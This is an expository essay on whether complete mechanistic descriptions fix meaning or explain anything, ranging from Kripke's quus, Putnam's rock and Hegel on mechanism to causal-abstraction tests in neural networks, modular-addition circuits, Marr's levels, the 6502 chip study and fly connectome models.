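Kripke's remaining objection is that what Jones means determines how she *should* answer, while a disposition is only a fact about how she would. Philosophers disagree about whether meaning imposes obligations, but most accept that it makes some uses of a word correct and others incorrect.

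In 2020, Jared Warren tried to solve the problem of mistakes by proposing that Jones means plus if she is stably disposed to give the sum in normal situations, roughly those in which she is clear-headed. One objection, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that Jones might have this disposition, mean some function like quus, and be getting her answers wrong. But this assumes that what she means is something beyond her stable dispositions, which Warren denies. Smith, who forgets to carry even when he is clear-headed, is a harder case for Warren. Warren would have to either say that Smith doesn't mean plus or count Smith's readiness to accept correction among the dispositions that matter.

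Kripke considered the suggestion that a person who adds is like an adding machine, whose construction embodies addition. If "machine" means a program, a sceptic can interpret its instructions in more than one way. If it means a physical object, it is finite and can break down. An eight-digit pocket calculator shows an error message for 99,999,999 + 1. It may be following the rule for addition and have run out of digits, or it may be following a rule on which the error message is the correct answer. If a worn contact stops the calculator from carrying, it perfectly computes addition without carrying, and we call this a malfunction because we know the designer wanted it to carry.

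These objections are much weaker when applied to the original quus. A calculator that adds column by column uses the same kind of circuit for every column. To compute quus, it would need an extra part that compares each number with 57 and switches the output to 5. An engineer with complete plans can check that there is no such part without ever entering 68 + 57. In 1983 David Lewis argued similarly about people that quadding means doing something different when the numbers get big, and that nothing in Jones constitutes an intention to do different things in different cases. Lewis also held that quus is a less natural function than plus, and so a worse candidate for what anyone means. Boghossian doubts that naturalness applies to mathematical functions, but the engineer's check does not depend on it.

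A calculator's plans don't settle whether it adds or adds only up to eight digits, or whether it adds badly or computes addition without carrying. Something outside the calculator, such as its designer's intention, could settle this. For a brain, some philosophers would appeal to evolutionary history instead.

Kripke's solution, offered on Wittgenstein's behalf, was to stop looking for a fact about Jones that settles which rule she follows. On this view, we may say that she means plus as long as her answers agree with her community's in enough cases. Critics reply that this assumes there are facts about when people comply with that standard, which the sceptic can also question.

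### Ross's argument that thought is not physical

James Ross, a philosopher at the University of Pennsylvania, went further, arguing in "Immaterial Aspects of Thought" (1992) that some thinking cannot be wholly physical. He held that some thinking has a completely definite form, as when someone adds, squares a number, or infers *q* from *p* and "if *p* then *q*". He argued that no physical process has a form that definite, because whatever a brain or machine does will also fit some incompatible function, as Jones's sums fit quus.

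Ross thought it self-defeating to deny that people have thoughts with a definite form. If nobody really infers *q* from a set of premises, but only does something that has resembled this inference so far, then nobody reasons validly, including anyone who argues against Ross. But this argument is too quick. An argument is valid because of its form, and to follow it a person has to draw its conclusion from its premises. It isn't obvious that the person must also be in a state that settles every other argument of that form, including those too long for anyone to read.

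Peter Dillard objected in 2011 that Ross had shown only that we may be unable to tell from a calculator's answers whether it adds, not that there is no fact about whether it does. Edward Feser, defending Ross in 2013, replied that Kripke's sceptic starts with all the physical facts, so more evidence wouldn't help. Feser is right about how the sceptic argues, but a calculator's plans rule out many functions that are consistent with its past answers. Ross therefore has to rely on what the plans don't settle, namely what the rule gives for sums beyond the machine's capacity and whether the machine is faulty or following an unusual rule.

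A more serious difficulty is that the same doubt applies to immaterial thoughts. Boghossian observed that the sceptical arguments depend only on what it is to have content, so they apply to "anything said to possess content, whether it was mental or not". Jones has had only finitely many thoughts about sums. Ross needs to explain how an immaterial state could make it true that she meant plus even for numbers she could never consider. He could say that meaning plus is a basic state with no further explanation, but Kripke thought this view desperate because it leaves the state "completely mysterious".

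Ross's view and a reduction to mechanisms are not the only options. Barry Stroud and others hold that we can't explain meaning without already using ideas such as *meaning* and *understanding*. If so, a mechanistic description would leave meaning unexplained, but the physical facts might still determine what Jones means. Boghossian goes further and argues from the problem of huge numbers that if facts about meaning are definite, other facts cannot determine them. The description would then omit facts as well as an explanation, but only if Jones's meaning is definite for numbers that nobody could ever add. If her meaning is slightly indefinite for those numbers, a description that leaves those cases open omits nothing.

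### Whether a rock runs every program

Hilary Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that ordinary physical objects fit the rules of every *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed number of states and rules for passing from one to another. Suppose an automaton passes through the states A, B, A, B. A rock passes through the physical states p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄, which all differ because its atoms keep moving. If "A" means "p₁ or p₃" and "B" means "p₂ or p₄", then the rock also passes through A, B, A, B, and so runs the automaton. John Searle suggested in 1990 that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules has the same structure as the program.

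If they were right, saying that a network finds triangles by counting sides would be uninformative, because the table under the camera would also count sides to find them.

David Chalmers replied in the 1990s that Putnam's labels cover only what the rock actually did, whereas a computation also specifies what would have happened from other states and with other inputs. But he found that a rock containing a reliable clock and a dial with many settings could meet this requirement for any automaton without inputs, because the clock and dial supply enough distinct states to label. He therefore proposed the *combinatorial state automaton*, in which each state is a list of values, each value belongs to a separate part of the object, and the parts must affect one another as the computation specifies.

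An object is very unlikely to match a program by accident if it has to pass to the right next state from every one of the program's possible states. A program with 20 memory cells that each hold 0 or 1 has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible states. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) makes the related reply that relabelling a wall's states does not make the wall produce independent outputs in response to different inputs.

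### Causal abstraction

Researchers can run this kind of test on artificial networks, because they can set any unit to any value and watch what follows. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, build on Chalmers's reply. They propose that a system implements an algorithm when the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the system. This requires a map τ from the system's states to the values of the algorithm's variables, and a matching map ω from *interventions* on the system, which are changes made from outside, to interventions on the algorithm. The two must agree about what happens:

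τ(the system's run after intervention i) = the algorithm's run after intervention ω(i).

A simplified version of one of their examples shows how this works. A network has four inputs, x₁ to x₄, each 0 or 1. Its middle layer has four units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃).

Its output is the size of the difference between h₁ + h₂ and h₃ + h₄, and an output of 0 means "yes". The proposed algorithm first checks whether x₁ matches x₂ (variable B₁) and whether x₃ matches x₄ (variable B₂), then returns "yes" if B₁ and B₂ are both true or both false. Under the map, B₁ is true when h₁ equals h₂, and B₂ is true when h₃ equals h₄.

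For the input 0, 0, 1, 1, both pairs match and the output is 0. For 1, 0, 1, 1, the first pair doesn't match, and h₁ is 1. Copying h₁ and h₂ from the second run into the first changes the output to 1, or "no", which is what the algorithm predicts if someone changes B₁ to false and leaves B₂ alone. Researchers call this an *interchange intervention*. They repeat it for many pairs of inputs and count how often the algorithm predicts the result.

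The test can distinguish algorithms that give the same answers. This network outputs "yes" exactly when the number of 1s is even, so an algorithm that compares x₁ with x₃ and x₂ with x₄ could give the same answers on all 16 inputs. The mechanism rules out that algorithm because nothing in the middle layer could stand for "x₁ matches x₃". The inputs 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 0, 0 both set all four units to 0, but x₁ matches x₃ only in the first.

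Finding some causal abstraction of a network is easy because, as *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) points out, the network's table of inputs and outputs already is one, with two variables. Most of the work is finding the variables between the input and the output. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that agreement under interventions does not by itself show where the network represents each of these variables.

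### When the map does the computing

Each variable in the small example had its own units, but in trained networks information about one variable is often spread over many units. Researchers therefore use an *alignment map*, a reversible function that turns a layer's activations into new coordinates. They change a coordinate, convert back to activations and run the rest of the network. They usually train the map so that the results of these interventions match the algorithm's as often as possible.

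Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test is empty if the map can be any reversible function. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, as pieces of text can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so each layer keeps all the information about the input.
- In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
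- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Under these conditions, *any* algorithm that solves the task is a causal abstraction of the network, as long as the interventions use only values that some input could produce.

The match between the network and the algorithm comes mostly from the map. Since the activations identify the input, a complicated enough map can convert them into the value the algorithm's variable would have for that input. When someone changes the value, the reverse map can convert it into activations that make the network give the algorithm's answer. A map can't do this for the four-input network, because its middle layer loses information. If the layer kept all four inputs, some map could compute "x₁ matches x₃" from it.

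The theorem proves only that such a map exists, and it doesn't cover networks that can't do the task. The experiments showed that training can find maps that fit well even for those networks. In a version of the matching problem that used lists of four numbers instead of single digits, an untrained network with random weights matched the algorithm in over 80 per cent of interventions when the map was complex.

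Another task used language models from the Pythia family. In one example, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to supply "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Only the larger models, with 160 million and 410 million weights, learned the task. Yet complex maps matched the algorithm perfectly to *untrained* models of every size.

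An untrained model cannot work out who received the mango. The map learned to do that, using the model's activations as a record of the sentence. Putnam likewise put the computation into the labels for his rock, but the map's labels also pass a test of what would have happened under other conditions.

Restricting the map restores some of the difference between trained and untrained networks. Linear maps, which in these experiments could only rotate or reflect the space of activations, approached a perfect match only for the fully trained 410-million-weight model, and their success roughly tracked the model's performance during training. But the restriction assumes that networks store variables along straight directions. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some do not, including a study in which language models represented the days of the week on a circle. They conclude that there is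 no principled way to decide how complex a map may be.

It may be better to judge a map by whether it works on new cases. The complex map for the mango task mostly failed when the test sentences contained names absent from training. Geiger and colleagues also argue that the question of which maps to allow is best explored together with generalisation and prediction. Kripke's problem has a practical counterpart here, since researchers fit the map to a finite set of interventions and then rely on it for others.

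### Linear maps that mislead

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that a match can be spurious even with a linear map. The paper studied how Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion weights, adds two-digit numbers. A plausible algorithm has a variable for whether the last digits carry, as they do in 27 + 64 but not in 18 + 11. If the model uses this algorithm, copying the value "no carry" from the second sum into the first should change its answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable in the model, but a slightly more flexible linear map found one that passed this test well.

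It did so by linking two unrelated directions in the activations. Suppose that c is 1 when the digits carry and −1 when they don't, and that the model doesn't use c at this point. Suppose also that s is normally 0, and that changing it to 2 raises the answer by ten while changing it to −2 lowers it by ten. The map replaces these with the coordinates u = c and v = s − c. For 27 + 64, c is 1 and s is 0, so v is −1. Changing u to −1, its value for 18 + 11, while keeping v fixed gives c = −1 and s = v + c = −2, so the answer falls by ten. The intervention has the predicted effect, although c never influences s when the model adds numbers without intervention.

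When the team removed the two directions that the map had found, the model's accuracy fell from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Removing random pairs of directions left it at 99.12 per cent on average. This suggests that the model hardly needs those two directions, but it isn't conclusive, because other parts of a network can compensate for a missing one. The positions of the activations also suggest that the model doesn't use the carry variable. When a model did use a variable, such as whether a sentence's subject is singular, the activations for singular subjects lay in the region that produces singular verbs before any intervention. With the carry variable, the activations for all the sums lay in a region where the answer didn't change, and only the intervention pushed them out of it.

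Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that an intervention can show that a part matters without showing what it does. They recommend stating what operation the part is supposed to perform, then predicting which other quantities should change and which should not. All these checks use facts about the mechanism, so the spurious carry variable is a reason to test more of those facts and does not support Putnam's claim that the facts allow every reading.

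### A network that adds modulo 113

In addition modulo 113, the numbers go round like the hours on a clock. After 112 comes 0, so 100 + 20 gives 7. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues published an analysis of a small network they had trained on this task. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of inputs, so a computer can run the network on all of them, and the sceptic can't appeal to sums too large to test. The test does have to cover all the pairs, because 6,441 of them have sums less than 113, and someone who tested only those could not tell this kind of addition from the ordinary kind.

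Partway through training, the network computed something like quus. The researchers trained it on 30 per cent of the pairs. It soon got those right but still got most of the others wrong, and only much later did it get the others right too. The early and late versions therefore agree on about 3,800 sums and differ on most of the rest. We can distinguish the two versions by their weights, though not by their answers to those 3,800 sums.

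In the late version, the researchers found that the network represents each number a as a point on a circle, by the values cos(wa) and sin(wa). Here w is 2πk/113 for some whole number k. The network combines two numbers using identities such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb),

which give the point for the sum. Going past a full turn takes care of the modulo. The network then scores each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 when c is correct. With k = 1, an answer that is off by one still scores 0.998, but with k = 52 it scores about −0.97. The network adds up the scores for a few values of k, so that the correct answer stands out.

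Ziqian Zhong and colleagues (2023) named this method the *clock*. In networks that combine their inputs more simply, they found another method, which they called the *pizza*. It uses the midpoint of the two points. On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and so does the midpoint of 12 and 4. The midpoint of 7 and 9, which also add up to 4 on a clock, lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. So pairs that add up to 4 have their midpoints on the line through 2 and 8, and the network can find the answer from that line. When two numbers are nearly opposite each other, their midpoint is close to the centre and the scores are weak. This doesn't happen with the clock method, so researchers can tell which method a network uses from the sizes of its scores, even if two networks give the same answers to every sum.

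Gavin McCracken and colleagues argued in 2025 that networks of both kinds carry out the same algorithm, described more abstractly. It combines several rough clues, each of which fits many answers, until only one answer fits them all. They and Zhong's team could agree about every weight in two networks and still disagree about whether the networks use the same algorithm, because that depends on how much detail counts as part of the algorithm.

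Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, treat whether networks share an algorithm as partly a matter of degree. They built networks that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, using four methods based on sorting and two based on counting. They then measured whether the networks shared an algorithm, without identifying which one. The measure averaged 0.43 among the sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting methods. It compares activations using linear transformations, so it relies on the same kind of assumption as linear alignment maps.

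The table and the weights also don't determine what the 113 input symbols, or *tokens*, stand for. The researchers label them 0 to 112. If we double every label modulo 113, so that token 1 stands for 2 and token 60 stands for 7, all 12,769 answers are still correct additions modulo 113. The circles inside the network give no reason to prefer either labelling, since doubling the labels only changes which k we assign to each circle.

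We can even read the network as multiplying. Let token t stand for the remainder when 4ᵗ is divided by 227. Tokens 1, 2 and 3 then stand for 4, 16 and 64. Given tokens 1 and 2, the network returns token 3, which matches 4 × 16 = 64. This reading works for every pair because 4ᵃ × 4ᵇ = 4ᵃ⁺ᵇ and 4¹¹³ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 227.

On all these readings, the network returns the same token for each pair, and its answers have the same cyclic pattern. The readings differ only in what the tokens represent. Facts outside the network can help to decide that, as they might for the frog. One such fact is that the researchers produced the training examples by adding numbers. If a bank then used the network to add up sums of money, the tokens would stand for those sums.

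The standard for mistakes also comes from outside the mechanism. If a trained network gets one of the 12,769 sums wrong, its weights explain that answer as fully as the others. The answer is an error because the researchers trained the network to add.

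## Why a complete description may still not be an explanation

The weights of the network that adds modulo 113 determine every answer it gives, but the researchers still had to discover that it was combining points on circles. A list of parts can be entirely accurate without showing the reader which parts matter. Hegel thought this was more than a practical difficulty, and argued that if mechanism were the only kind of explanation, no description would explain anything.

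### Hegel's argument about mechanism

Kreines (2004), in *Hegel's Critique of Pure Mechanism*, reconstructs Hegel's argument in the *Science of Logic* (1812–1816). Hegel took his definition of mechanism from Kant, for whom a mechanical explanation accounts for a whole by its parts, their forces and "their capacity to combine by themselves". In one of Kant's examples, spruce trees thrive in sandy soil left behind by the sea, but the movements of the water, not the benefit to the trees, explain how the sand got there. Kant thought that the parts of a living thing are there because of what they do for the whole, and that this kind of explanation excludes a mechanical one.

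Hegel asked what would follow if everything that has an explanation had a mechanical one. Every object would be an aggregate, a collection of parts that behave independently of the whole they make up. Kreines gives the example of his cat, who is black and not pink, whatever anyone prefers. But if she is only an aggregate, treating her as one cat is no better than treating her as many atoms, or as a tiny part of the solar system.

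Many true descriptions of a cat don't explain how she digests her food. One could state her distance from Saturn or the Golden Gate Bridge, or divide her into imaginary cubes and record what is in each. To say why these descriptions don't explain digestion, one has to hold that some ways of dividing up the cat, and some of her relations to other things, are better than others. Hegel argued that if everything is an aggregate, all these divisions and relations are equally arbitrary. Nothing would then separate the descriptions that explain digestion from those that are merely true, and the claim that only mechanisms explain would lose its meaning.

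Adding detail to a description does not by itself make it an explanation. A complete description of the universe would include both the acid in a cat's stomach and the cat's distance from Saturn, without showing which of them matters.

Citing laws of nature doesn't settle which concepts belong in an explanation. Hegel made fun of the appeal to laws in the *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807), where a housewife remarks that it rains every time she dries her washing. Even if this happened to be true for her whole life, her washing wouldn't explain the rain. To tell laws from coincidences, we need a reason to think that "mass" is a suitable concept for stating laws and "washing day" is not. Hegel thought that appealing to forces doesn't help either. If "gravity" is just a name for a pattern in how things move, it redescribes the pattern. If it is a further thing behind the pattern, it adds one more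 item to the description, and someone still has to say why that item is relevant.

One could say instead that laws are the generalisations in whichever theory best combines simplicity with explanatory power. Generalisations about washing days would not be part of such a theory. Kreines thinks this reply leads towards Hegel's conclusion, because it accounts for laws by the aim of scientific inquiry, and an aim is a purpose. Hegel accepted that mechanisms explain things, including that gravity explains how bodies move around a centre, but he held that mechanical explanation depends on some form of explanation by purposes.

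According to Kreines, the argument needs two premises. The first is that the difference between explaining and describing is objective and does not depend on anybody's interests. The second is that philosophers can and should account for this difference. Someone could reject the second premise and treat it as a basic fact that some things explain others, but it would then be unclear how we recognise the difference.

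Most people who call themselves mechanists today hold a weaker view than the one Hegel attacked. Kant used "mechanism" for explanations that mention no special organisation of the whole, whereas a mechanistic description now includes how the parts are connected. Shuffling the triangle device's weights changes what it does, so it is not an aggregate in Hegel's sense. But Hegel's question still applies. The device's description could also record the distance in millimetres between each pair of components and the day a worker fitted each one, and we need some way to leave those facts out.

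### Testing which parts matter

The philosopher Carl Craver proposed in *Explaining the Brain* (2007) that what a part does is relevant to what the whole does if each can be changed by changing the other. He called this *mutual manipulability*.

A drug that stops the cells in a cat's stomach from secreting acid makes the stomach worse at breaking down protein, and feeding the cat makes those cells secrete more acid. Acid secretion therefore passes the test in both directions. Carrying the cat a mile further from the Golden Gate Bridge doesn't affect her digestion, so her distance from the bridge fails the test regardless of what anyone is interested in.

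The second half of the test is meant to exclude conditions that digestion merely requires. A cat in a room without air would stop digesting, but feeding her hardly changes the air in the room. The heart is a less clear case, because stopping it stops digestion and a meal also makes it pump more blood to the gut. By this test, the heartbeat seems to be part of digestion. A mechanist could accept that, or could require that interfering with a part have a more specific effect than stopping digestion altogether.

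The imaginary cubes look like a harder case for Craver than the bridge. Destroying a cube that includes some of the stomach wall would affect digestion, and feeding the cat would change what goes on inside the cube. But if we move the sides of the cube by a millimetre, the drug still has the same effect on the acid and the cat's digestion. We can say what the drug did without mentioning cubes. To explain why destroying a cube did harm, we have to say which cells were in it.

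Critics had accused mechanists of believing that every added detail improves an explanation. Craver and David Kaplan replied in "Are More Details Better?" (2020) that a complete explanation contains all the *relevant* details and no others. Which details are relevant depends on the contrast being explained, such as why the triangle device printed its word rather than nothing. They treated completeness as an ideal that a useful explanation need not reach.

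By this standard, a complete mechanistic description is too long to be an explanation. Given a contrast, anyone with enough time could work out from the description which parts are relevant to it, but the description does not supply the contrast.

### Saying what is to be explained

To follow the instruction "change the part and see whether the whole changes", someone has to know which change to look for. A cat's stomach digests food, but it also gurgles and gives off heat, and different features of the stomach matter to each. McClamrock (1991), in *Marr's Three Levels*, points out that someone who thought the heart was for making noise would study the resonant frequencies of its chambers. Similarly, someone who thought a computer was a radio transmitter would measure its clock frequency and ignore the difference between the voltages that stand for 0 and 1.

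So the relevance test needs a functional description of the whole. In the triangle device, the printer's ink is relevant to why the device can print at all, but not to why it printed its word for a triangle and nothing for a square. The ink was the same both times, so copying its state from one run into the other would change nothing. But copying the activation of unit 412 from the square run into the triangle run would stop the device from printing.

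The concept *triangle* comes from outside the device, as an idealist might point out, since the engineer used it to choose which cards to compare. But the device limits which concepts will work. If the engineer instead sorted the cards by whether a colleague liked them, the test would find no unit whose activation consistently differed between the two sets, unless the colleague's taste happened to follow the shapes. Sorting them into triangles and other figures works because of how the device is built. So even if the engineer can group the cards in any way, some groupings explain what the device does better than others.

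This answers much of Hegel's argument. Our interests may determine which question we ask without determining its answer. A Hegelian could still ask why digestion is more worth explaining than gurgling. Perhaps it isn't, since a vet with a stethoscope has good reason to explain the gurgling. The claim that the stomach is *for* digesting goes further, and Kant thought such claims required a different kind of explanation from mechanism. Since Darwin, people have been able to support them with the history of natural selection, as Millikan and Neander do for the frog. That explanation goes beyond a description of one cat, but it doesn't require a purpose that existed before natural selection.

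### Marr's three levels

David Marr rejected Barlow's claim that an account of what each cell does is enough. He wanted scientists to begin with what a system does. In *Vision* (1982), he compared studying perception through neurons alone to "trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers" (quoted in the University of Basel's *Three Levels of Analyses*). He thought the shapes of feathers and wings make sense only once we understand aerodynamics.

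Marr distinguished three levels at which one has to understand any machine that processes information, and he illustrated them with a cash register:

- The *computational* level covers what the device does and why. A cash register adds.
- The *algorithmic* level covers how it represents the numbers and what steps it takes. It might use ordinary decimal digits, add them from right to left and carry when a column exceeds 9.
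- The *implementational* level covers the physical parts that carry out these steps, such as notched wheels or electronic circuits.

A child adding with pencil and paper may use the same algorithm as a cash register, though the two have no parts in common.

Marr explained why a cash register should add by looking at what shoppers expect. A customer who buys only a loaf should pay the price of the loaf. The total should not depend on the order of the goods, or on whether the customer splits them into two piles and pays for each separately. A customer who buys something and then returns it should end up paying nothing. Marr said these rules define addition.

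Marr's four rules don't quite force a cash register to add. A register that cubed every price, added the cubes and took the cube root of the result would obey all four, yet charge about £1.26 for two loaves at £1 each. We also need a rule that any number of identical items costs that many times the price of one. Then a 3p item costs the same as three 1p sweets, and a 2p item the same as two, so together they cost the same as five sweets, which is 5p. With this extra rule, Marr's explanation shows why any fair register has to add, whatever it is made of. An engineer could learn that a register adds by studying its wheels, but would have to look at how the shop uses it to learn why it should.

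Marr made a similar point about the grandmother cell. If someone found one, he wrote, we would know that it existed, but not why it was there or how the brain could build it from the outputs of other known cells. His point applies to the unit that responded to Halle Berry, since the recordings did not show which inputs from other cells made it respond. A complete mechanistic description would include those inputs and whatever produced them, so it would explain how the brain builds the cell, but not why the cell is there.

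A complete description of a bird's feathers and muscles and the air around them would be enough to work out whether the bird stays up. But someone who had only that description would not know why bats can fly without feathers. Aerodynamics explains both by identifying what birds and bats have in common, which is wings that push air downwards. This kind of explanation shows which details, such as feathers, could have been different without changing the result. The full description provides that information only if someone thinks to compare the bird with other things.

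McClamrock argues that Marr conflated the distinction between larger and smaller parts with the distinction between what a thing does in its setting and what it is like on its own. In the carburettor of an old car, a valve above the fuel jets is a choke, and the same valve below them is a throttle. However finely we describe the valve, we can't tell which it is without describing the rest of the carburettor. Likewise, an instruction to store a number in a computer's memory may record a carried digit at one point in a program and add a letter to a line of text at another. Craver's *Levels* also separates Marr's levels from levels of mechanisms, where a whole is one level above its parts.

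This makes Marr's computational level less mysterious. Some facts about function that are missing from a description of a part will appear in a description of the larger system that contains it. Describing the carburettor is enough to show what its valve is for, but showing what a cash register is for requires describing the shop and its customers. McClamrock also doubts that there are exactly three levels. A computer may run one program on top of another, which runs on top of a third, and he thinks that only research can show how many such layers a brain has.

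### Howling radios and video games

Scientists often try to find out what a part is for by removing it. The British psychologist Richard Gregory warned against this in 1961. Removing a resistor from a radio may make the radio howl, but this does not mean the resistor was a "howl suppressor". The radio without the resistor is a different circuit, in which, for example, some of the amplifier's output may leak back into its input. Gregory was thinking of physiologists who had damaged part of an animal's brain, found that the animal then did more of something, and concluded that the part was there to suppress that behavior.

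The resistor does affect whether the radio howls, but it is a mistake to infer that the resistor is there to prevent howling. Craver's test supports only the first claim.

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried the methods of neuroscience on a device that engineers already understand, the MOS 6502 processor used in the Apple I computer. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors (tiny electronic switches) are connected. The resulting simulation gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire at each moment.

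Engineers also know how the chip works. It reads one instruction at a time from memory and decodes it. The decoded instruction switches on other parts of the chip, such as small stores called registers and a circuit that adds. That circuit is made of smaller adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording could therefore compare what their analyses found with the kind of explanation they hoped to get.

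They simulated the chip starting up three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They then disabled each transistor in turn by fixing it permanently in the "on" state, and checked whether the game still got as far as drawing its first picture. Disabling 1,565 of the transistors made no difference. Another 1,560 stopped all three games, 200 stopped two and 186 stopped only one. (These published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

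Each transistor on the chip helps with some simple operation, such as adding two binary digits, and none specialises in a game. Damage to a transistor presumably stopped only one game because that game used a certain operation before its first picture and the others did not, or used it in a way that the damage didn't affect. A different set of games would have given a different list of transistors that seemed specific to one game. If the chip were a brain, someone might conclude from the same results that it had "Donkey Kong transistors".

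Other standard methods did little better. The activity of some transistors varied strongly with the brightness of the latest dot on the screen, but the ones that Jonas and Kording examined had no direct role in setting that brightness. Activity averaged over regions of the chip had brain-like rhythms, but these were by-products of the computation. The researchers also looked for influence between regions by checking whether past activity in one helped to predict activity in another, which revealed some real connections and missed others. When they summarised the activity of all the transistors as six patterns, one pattern followed the chip's clock and another followed the signal that switches it between reading and writing. Those findings were correct, but they did not explain how the chip runs a program.

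Jonas and Kording remark that they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip had them. This supports Marr's view that it helps to know what a system does before examining its parts. The network that adds modulo 113 is also consistent with this view, because Nanda's team knew they had trained it to add, although they did not design the method it used.

Jonas and Kording acknowledge that the chip differs from a brain in many ways. Engineers designed it, and its transistors are all of one type and always behave the same way. A brain evolved, has hundreds of types of nerve cell, and can sometimes use one region to make up for damage to another. A typical nerve cell also has thousands of times as many inputs as a transistor. But they argue that most of these differences should make the chip easier to understand than a brain, so a method that fails on the chip deserves suspicion.

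But the chip may be harder to understand than a brain in one respect, because it is a general-purpose processor. What makes *Donkey Kong* different from *Space Invaders* is the program on the cartridge, not the processor. Parts of a brain may be more specialised than that. The cells Barlow and Levick found in the rabbit's retina respond to movement whatever else the rabbit is doing, and Jonas and Kording themselves mention that losing one particular nerve cell can markedly change a fly's behaviour.

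The experiment's test was also very coarse, because whether a game draws its first picture depends on thousands of operations. Jonas and Kording say that disabling transistors would be more informative if they could make the chip repeat a single mathematical operation. If an experimenter asked only why the chip gave 12 for 7 + 5, the transistors that mattered would mostly be in the adder and the parts that carry numbers to and from it. In Craver and Kaplan's terms, a better contrast would have picked out more informative parts. So the study is good evidence that complete data and standard methods don't guarantee an explanation, but weaker evidence that such methods can't work when the question is well chosen.

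Lindsay (2022) argues in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* that artificial neural networks would be a better test. Their units work roughly like nerve cells, and experimenters can record and change all of them. Nobody knows in advance how a trained network does its task. Lindsay counts this as an advantage, because researchers who know the answer may steer a method towards it without noticing. She proposes using a method to form a hypothesis about a network, then testing the hypothesis with new experiments on the same network.

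Work of this kind has already weakened the common assumption among neuroscientists that a cell matters for seeing something if it responds strongly and selectively to it. Lindsay cites several studies of artificial networks in which the selectivity of single units was a poor predictor of how well the network performed, and in some cases networks with more selective units did worse.

Lindsay agrees with Jonas and Kording that complete knowledge of the parts may leave scientists without a satisfying explanation. She sees no guarantee that every trained network has a simple explanation, but she thinks it reasonable to expect a description of how a network works that is shorter than a list of all its weights and activations. How much shorter it must be to provide understanding is partly a matter of judgement.

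### The wiring of a fly's visual system

Biologists can now map every connection in some pieces of brain, but such a map, called a *connectome*, leaves out much of what each cell does. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues tried to fill the gaps by assuming what the circuit is for.

One model of the part of a fruit fly's brain that detects movement has 45,669 cells of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. The connectome shows which cells connect and through how many synapses, and molecular data show whether each connection excites or inhibits. These data do not include how quickly each type of cell responds, its resting voltage, or the strength of a single synapse. Assuming that cells of the same type are alike reduces the unknowns from more than a million numbers to 734.

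To set those numbers, the team trained the model to detect motion in clips from an animated film. A small extra network estimated which way things were moving from the activity of the model's cells. It received activity from only one moment at a time, so it could not detect motion by itself. The training used no recordings from living flies. The team trained 50 models from different starting values, then compared the models' cells with recordings of real cells from 26 earlier studies.

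Some cells in the fly respond more to light getting brighter and others to light getting dimmer. Biologists knew the preference of 32 cell types, and the median response across the 50 models was right for all of them. The single model that was best at detecting motion got 30 right. The models also correctly predicted that cells called T4 respond to moving bright edges and cells called T5 to moving dark edges. But they made some mistakes. For example, the best group of models predicted the wrong response to a brief flash for a type called Tm4.

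The team then tested what the wiring and the task each contributed. When they kept the full wiring but gave the 734 unknown numbers random values, the model still predicted well which cells prefer brighter or dimmer light. But it predicted poorly which cells respond to the direction of motion and which direction each prefers. Models that had learned the task, but were built using only which types of cell connect, predicted the cells' activity badly. A later preprint, *The (Butter)fly Dream* (2026), uses a similar control, an untrained model with the same connections, synapse counts and signs as the trained ones, but with everything that training would change left at its starting value.

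In the relevance test, a functional description helps to select from facts we already have, whereas in the fly model it helped to estimate unmeasured facts about the parts. A biologist who could measure how quickly each cell responds and how strong each synapse is could predict the circuit's activity without assuming that it detects motion. The assumption's success is evidence that evolution has adapted those cells and synapses for detecting motion, but it does not show that the circuit contains anything besides its parts.

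Once training had set the 734 numbers, the team had a complete description of each model but still had to look for an explanation. They traced the signals arriving at a single T4 cell. Excitation comes quickly from cells in the middle of its part of the visual field, and inhibition comes later from cells to one side, much as in Barlow and Levick's scheme for the rabbit's retina. This explanation is short and mentions only a handful of the 64 cell types.

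Yet the same wiring and the same task did not always produce that mechanism. In the fly, a subtype called T4c responds to upward motion. It did so in some of the models, but in others it responded to downward motion or had no preferred direction. In the "downward" models, two types of cell that send signals to T4c had swapped their preferences for brighter and dimmer light. The "upward" models did best at the task, but their average error was only about 0.4 per cent lower than that of the "downward" models. A recording of T4c in a real fly is better evidence of which mechanism is right, and the models that match it also have the right preferences in the two types of input cell.

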